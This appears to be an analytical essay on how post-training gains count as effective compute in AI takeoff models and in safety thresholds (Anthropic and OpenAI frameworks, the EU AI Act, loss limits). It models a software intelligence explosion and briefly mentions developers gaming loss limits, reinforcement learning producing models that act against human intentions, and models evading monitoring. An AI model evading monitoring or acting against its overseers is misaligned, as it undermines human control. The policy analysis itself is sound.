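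Comparing models with similar index scores would help to settle this. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores 136.4 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2, well within each other's intervals. If both kinds of gain lie on one scale, the two models should also score about the same on each benchmark. If o1-mini is instead far ahead in mathematics and far behind in factual recall, and two plain models with similar index scores show no such split, then the index hides a difference that more pretraining would not have produced.

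## How the estimates enter takeoff models and safety thresholds

A conversion between post-training and pretraining that works for small changes is enough for a developer planning the next training run, but forecasters and regulators need more. Takeoff models, which forecast how fast AI would improve once it does AI research itself, usually combine all software progress into one number. Safety rules often set a compute threshold. In both cases, someone has to decide how much a post-training gain counts.

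### How research raises effective compute

With $S$ for the software factor and $C$ for physical training compute, effective compute is

$$E = S \times C$$

In a takeoff model, more effective compute makes AI more capable, so it can do more AI research. That research finds better algorithms and data, which raise $S$. A higher $S$ makes AI even more capable on the same chips, and the loop repeats. If progress keeps accelerating without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

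Epoch AI explains that this depends on the returns to software research, $r$. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, $S$ grows by a factor of $2^r$. Doubling $S$ therefore requires $2^{1/r}$ times the total effort. If AI does all the research, and its effort grows in proportion to $S$, each doubling of $S$ takes

$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median, each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the previous one. At the low end it takes 2.8 times as long.

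Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort, so the result depends on whether they count post-training. Epoch AI notes that existing estimates assume software efficiency grew 3-fold a year, while its own best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10-fold. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, this change multiplies $r$ by $\ln 10 / \ln 3$, or about 2.1. That would raise an estimate of 0.6, at which progress would fizzle out, to 1.26, at which it would accelerate. This correction may be too large, because developers spent a great deal of labour and compute on reasoning training, and an estimate that counts the gains should also count that effort.

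### Where three models put post-training

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) divides AI research into many tasks. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) summarises it, the model forecasts the gap in effective compute between AI that can automate 20 percent of these tasks and AI that can automate all of them. Its single software multiplier could in principle include post-training gains, but Davidson based the multiplier's growth mainly on studies of training efficiency, which left most of those gains out. The model predicted human-level AI in 2040 with Davidson's settings, and newer data on compute and algorithms move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

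Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) counts post-training gains separately from compute and algorithmic efficiency, which it estimates each add about half an order of magnitude a year. It groups reinforcement learning from human feedback, chain of thought, tools and scaffolds as "unhobbling", because they remove obstacles that keep a model from using the ability it has. Aschenbrenner thinks these gains are hard to express as effective compute but at least roughly as large as the other two. Keeping them separate avoids a doubtful conversion, but a forecaster who borrows the framework has to check that the software rate doesn't already include post-training. Epoch AI's 10-fold rate does, so adding unhobbling to it would count those gains twice.

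The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes post-training in the multiplier. Its model defines effective compute as the training compute needed to match the current frontier using the training process of a fixed date. The original version inferred this from METR's time horizons, which are measured on finished models running in scaffolds. Anything that lengthens the time horizon therefore raises effective compute, including reasoning training, better tools and longer answers. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) added a method they prefer for estimating how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. This method also includes post-training, and it doesn't require estimating how much pretraining each technique is worth.

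The AI Futures model still depends on a single scale, effective compute. It distinguishes coding from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, but both improve as effective compute rises. If reinforcement learning improves coding far more than research taste, the model will overestimate the taste of its AI researchers.

### From a tenfold gain to a tenfold multiplier

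Epoch AI's central estimate for early reasoning training is a gain of about 10 on a few benchmarks. Treating this as a tenfold rise in $S$ is useful in a takeoff model only if the gain holds for AI research, persists at larger scale and leaves enough compute to run the AI researchers. Further gains must also follow for the loop to continue.

Most of the evidence for the gain comes from science questions and competition mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Nobody can check a choice of research direction so quickly, and progress on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. The best evidence that the gain extends to research is that AI now seems to speed up research at the leading companies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its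 historical rate. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but it would not be surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. These estimates indicate that current models help with research, but they don't separate the effect of post-training from that of pretraining, which also improved in 2026.

Epoch AI reports that, according to one of the people who pretrained GPT-4.5, many software innovations work on small models but disappoint on large ones. Reasoning training probably helps large models more. Epoch AI thinks it would have been wasted on a model like GPT-2 but became very valuable at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the gain is unlikely to vanish as models grow. But if much of past software progress came from applying a few good ideas to ever larger training runs, progress will slow when the supply of chips stops growing, however many AI researchers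 there are. Epoch AI calls this a compute bottleneck and leans towards thinking it will prevent an intelligence explosion. The best counterargument is that better data may not need larger runs, and AI researchers could produce a great many new problems for reinforcement learning.

The methods behind these gains also use extra compute every time a model runs. If a method samples 30 answers in parallel and picks one, the same chips can support only a thirtieth as many AI researchers. Useful labour falls by less than that, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. The AI Futures model by default raises the amount of parallel coding labour to the power 0.5, so a 30-fold cut reduces useful labour by a factor of only about 5.5. The method is worthwhile if it improves each researcher's work by more than that. A chain of thought 30 times as long is harder to justify, because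 it slows each researcher down instead of reducing their number. But researchers often have to wait for experiments anyway, so slower thinking may not delay their work much.

Finally, developers can introduce long chains of thought only once. If that change multiplies $S$ by 10 in one year and no comparable change follows, $S$ stays ten times higher, but its growth returns to the old rate. However, Forethought estimates that training efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI can automate AI research. With about four of those orders of magnitude, an AI trained with $10^{28}$ FLOP would match the efficiency of human learning. Forethought acknowledges that the rest involves a fair amount of guesswork. The estimate covers all software, so it is of little use for judging how much more post-training can contribute.

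A modeller can reasonably include reasoning training as a single jump in $S$, with a smaller factor for research than for mathematics, and subtract the inference compute it uses from the research budget. Treating it as a permanent tenfold yearly gain has much less support. Epoch AI estimates about a 15 percent chance of an explosion that adds five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

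### Software progress with and without post-training

Published rates of software progress differ partly because they measure different things. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss had fallen about 3-fold a year. This rate excludes post-training, while rates from benchmarks include at least some of it. Epoch AI lists both kinds, including a 2025 estimate by Scher.

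| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Benchmarks | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | Benchmarks | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | Benchmarks | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

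The difference between the first row and the others does not cleanly measure post-training, because the studies cover different years and even the benchmark-based rates mostly reflect pretraining, as data on post-training compute are lacking. Anthropic's safety policy gives a separate figure for post-training, also 3-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 9-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's guess, but Anthropic gave no reasoning for its figure.

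The effect also appears in estimates of software's share of progress. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives 35 percent from Epoch AI's website and about 50 percent from an informal estimate by Ho, which is apparently higher because it includes post-training. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software improves about 2.2-fold a year at a 35 percent share (measured in logarithms) and 4.5-fold at a 50 percent share.

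The highest well-known figure, about 60-fold a year, measures "catch-up", which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after a model first reaches it. Scher took levels on an index of ten benchmarks, found the models at each level that had set a new record for the least training compute, and fitted a line through them to get a yearly rate. The rates ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold. Averaging their logarithms, with weights chosen by judgement, gives 57-fold.

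Such a wide spread suggests that the method is fragile. The 30,000-fold rate comes from six record-setting models released within seven months. One critic argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Removing both lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16, so these two models account for only a small part of the estimate. More serious objections are that newer models are more likely to have trained on material resembling the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, which the method doesn't count.

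Even a correct catch-up rate would be the wrong input for a takeoff model, because part of it comes from distillation, which does little for a developer at the frontier. The rate is more relevant to regulators, who need to know how soon other developers can reproduce a dangerous model. If a capability first takes $10^{26}$ FLOP, it takes $10^{25}$ after about two years if the required compute falls 3-fold per year, one year if it falls 10-fold, and less than seven months if it falls 60-fold.

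Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks even the lower rates are misleading. He estimates that better learning algorithms have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the Transformer and a correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and text. He considers the 3-fold rate from pretraining loss mostly an artefact. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, the usual method records new progress each time someone trains a larger Transformer, even if the algorithm has not changed.

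Byrnes also questions an estimate of 4-fold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. That rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects that the estimate includes the work of keeping ever larger clusters of chips running efficiently. If so, a forecaster who multiplies it by the growth in compute counts that work twice.

As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about \$43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent program that matches it for \$73. He splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes stresses that he is not an expert, and the split is a guess. The comparison also involves a very small model and leaves out reasoning training.

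Byrnes thinks the gains from reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools cannot really be quantified as efficiency. He is right about tools that give a model access to something it lacked, but he goes too far on reasoning training, because researchers can convert its gain on a particular test into equivalent training compute. His objection also applies to any single yearly rate meant to include everything. With post-training included, the evidence supports growth of several-fold a year, but it hardly narrows the estimate further.

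### Safety buffers and effective-compute triggers

A developer that tests a model before release tests it with the enhancements available at the time. Users may have better ones a year later. In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a safety buffer, a margin for improvements that people might make after the test. If plain models become dangerous at a compute level $D$, and enhancements during a model's life are likely to have a combined gain of $G$, precautions should begin at

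$$D / G$$

If $D$ is $10^{27}$ FLOP and $G$ is 10, then $D/G$ is $10^{26}$ FLOP. The buffer has to be larger if a company publishes the model's parameters, because the company can't withdraw them when someone finds a better technique. It also has to cover whatever inference compute an attacker can afford for a few important attempts.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to give warning about a factor of 6 in effective compute before the danger point. At Anthropic's informal rate of 3-fold a year, three months of post-training improvements add a factor of 1.3. Multiplied by the fourfold increase in effective compute, this gives 5.3, just inside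 the buffer. A new technique with a gain of 10 would exceed the buffer by itself. For a model in use for two years, the yearly factors of 4 to 40 behind SaferAI's trend would require a buffer of 16 to 1,600.

The first version of Anthropic's policy defined effective compute to include improvements in fine-tuning as well as pretraining, but its example of how to track it was loss on a test set, which would miss reasoning training. The second version, in October 2024, kept the factor of 4 but applied it to automated tests in the areas of risk. It also required a full assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated, instead of converting those improvements into compute. The third version, from 2026, puts more weight on regular risk reports.

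OpenAI made a similar change. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The April 2025 version applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and to significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it. These triggers can cover a new scaffold or tool, which adds nothing to training compute. They also require more judgement, since the company has to decide which changes are significant.

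### Thresholds in training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. When EU officials drafted the Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and Epoch AI considers the threshold reasonable for that period.

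The Act counts post-training compute, but it weights every operation equally. On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high setting scored 77 percent and GPT-4o scored 48 percent, though o1 probably used less than 10 percent more training compute. Epoch AI expects that the same amount of extra pretraining would have changed the score very little. A model with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of pretraining and another 10 percent of reasoning training would total $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the threshold. If the reasoning training gave a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the model would perform on some tests like a model without reasoning training that used $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nine times the threshold.

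The count can leave out other contributions entirely. When a small model is distilled from a larger one, current rules typically count only the small model's training. They also omit the compute for reward models, which can strongly affect how well reinforcement learning works. Tools and scaffolds add nothing to the count because they require no training.

The rule for modified models has a similar weakness. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most enhancements in the 2023 survey used less than 1 percent of the original compute, and early reasoning training used perhaps 1 to 10 percent. A company could therefore achieve a tenfold gain without reaching the limit, while one that extended pretraining by 40 percent would exceed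 it for a gain of about 1.4 times. Cursor's Composer 2.5 would also exceed it if its post-training used several times the original compute, as estimated.

Better pretraining also weakens fixed thresholds, because a company can lead the field with models that fall below them. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said some of the Claude models trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026 advanced the frontier. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, and California's 2025 law on frontier models both used that figure as their threshold.

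Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. Outsiders can audit the figure afterwards, and it means the same thing at every company. A threshold can select models for closer testing without measuring their capabilities exactly. It mainly has to avoid missing dangerous models, so regulators can set it low and accept that it will include some harmless ones. The EU Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results and the tools it can use.

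### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) would limit training by loss instead of compute. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the methods that now monitor a model's chain of thought. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit accounts for better pretraining algorithms, because a developer that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute still reaches the limit.

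Comparing loss per token across companies would take some care. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300, the one that splits it into 1,300 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 1,800 has a loss of 0.72. That difference is about as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would remove the difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

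They worry more about deliberate evasion, because a developer that wants to stay within the limit has a reason to make its model's loss look worse than it is. In their extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur there. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler version.

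Kaplan's main objections concern reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he notes that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. He also expects that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

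How far developers could get this way depends on the returns to reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on pretraining and 0.1 on reinforcement learning, and that, as Ord estimates, the gain grows with the cube root of reinforcement-learning compute. If the budget grows tenfold and no limit applies, scaling both stages gives a combined gain of about 22. If pretraining has to stay at 1 unit, reinforcement learning can grow 100-fold, for a gain of 4.6, which is half the progress in logarithms. With the next tenfold increase, the capped developer gains only a factor of 2.2, about a quarter of the uncapped progress in logarithms. On these assumptions, a cap would push developers toward reinforcement learning, as Kaplan says, but would also slow them down more with each budget increase.

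Better training methods could weaken the cap's effect. The developer could also use better pretraining algorithms to reach the permitted loss with a smaller model, which would reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning and for running the model. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. How long a cap would limit finished models depends on whether reinforcement learning can keep creating new abilities, as it did in the robot-factory experiments.

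Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, because a limit that covers only pretraining would still slow progress and could be the start of a broader standard. They would also restrict algorithmic research, since methods that companies discover but can't use under the cap could cause a sudden jump in capabilities once the cap ended. Kaplan would also track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Researchers can measure all three on the trained system, without converting its post-training into equivalent pretraining.
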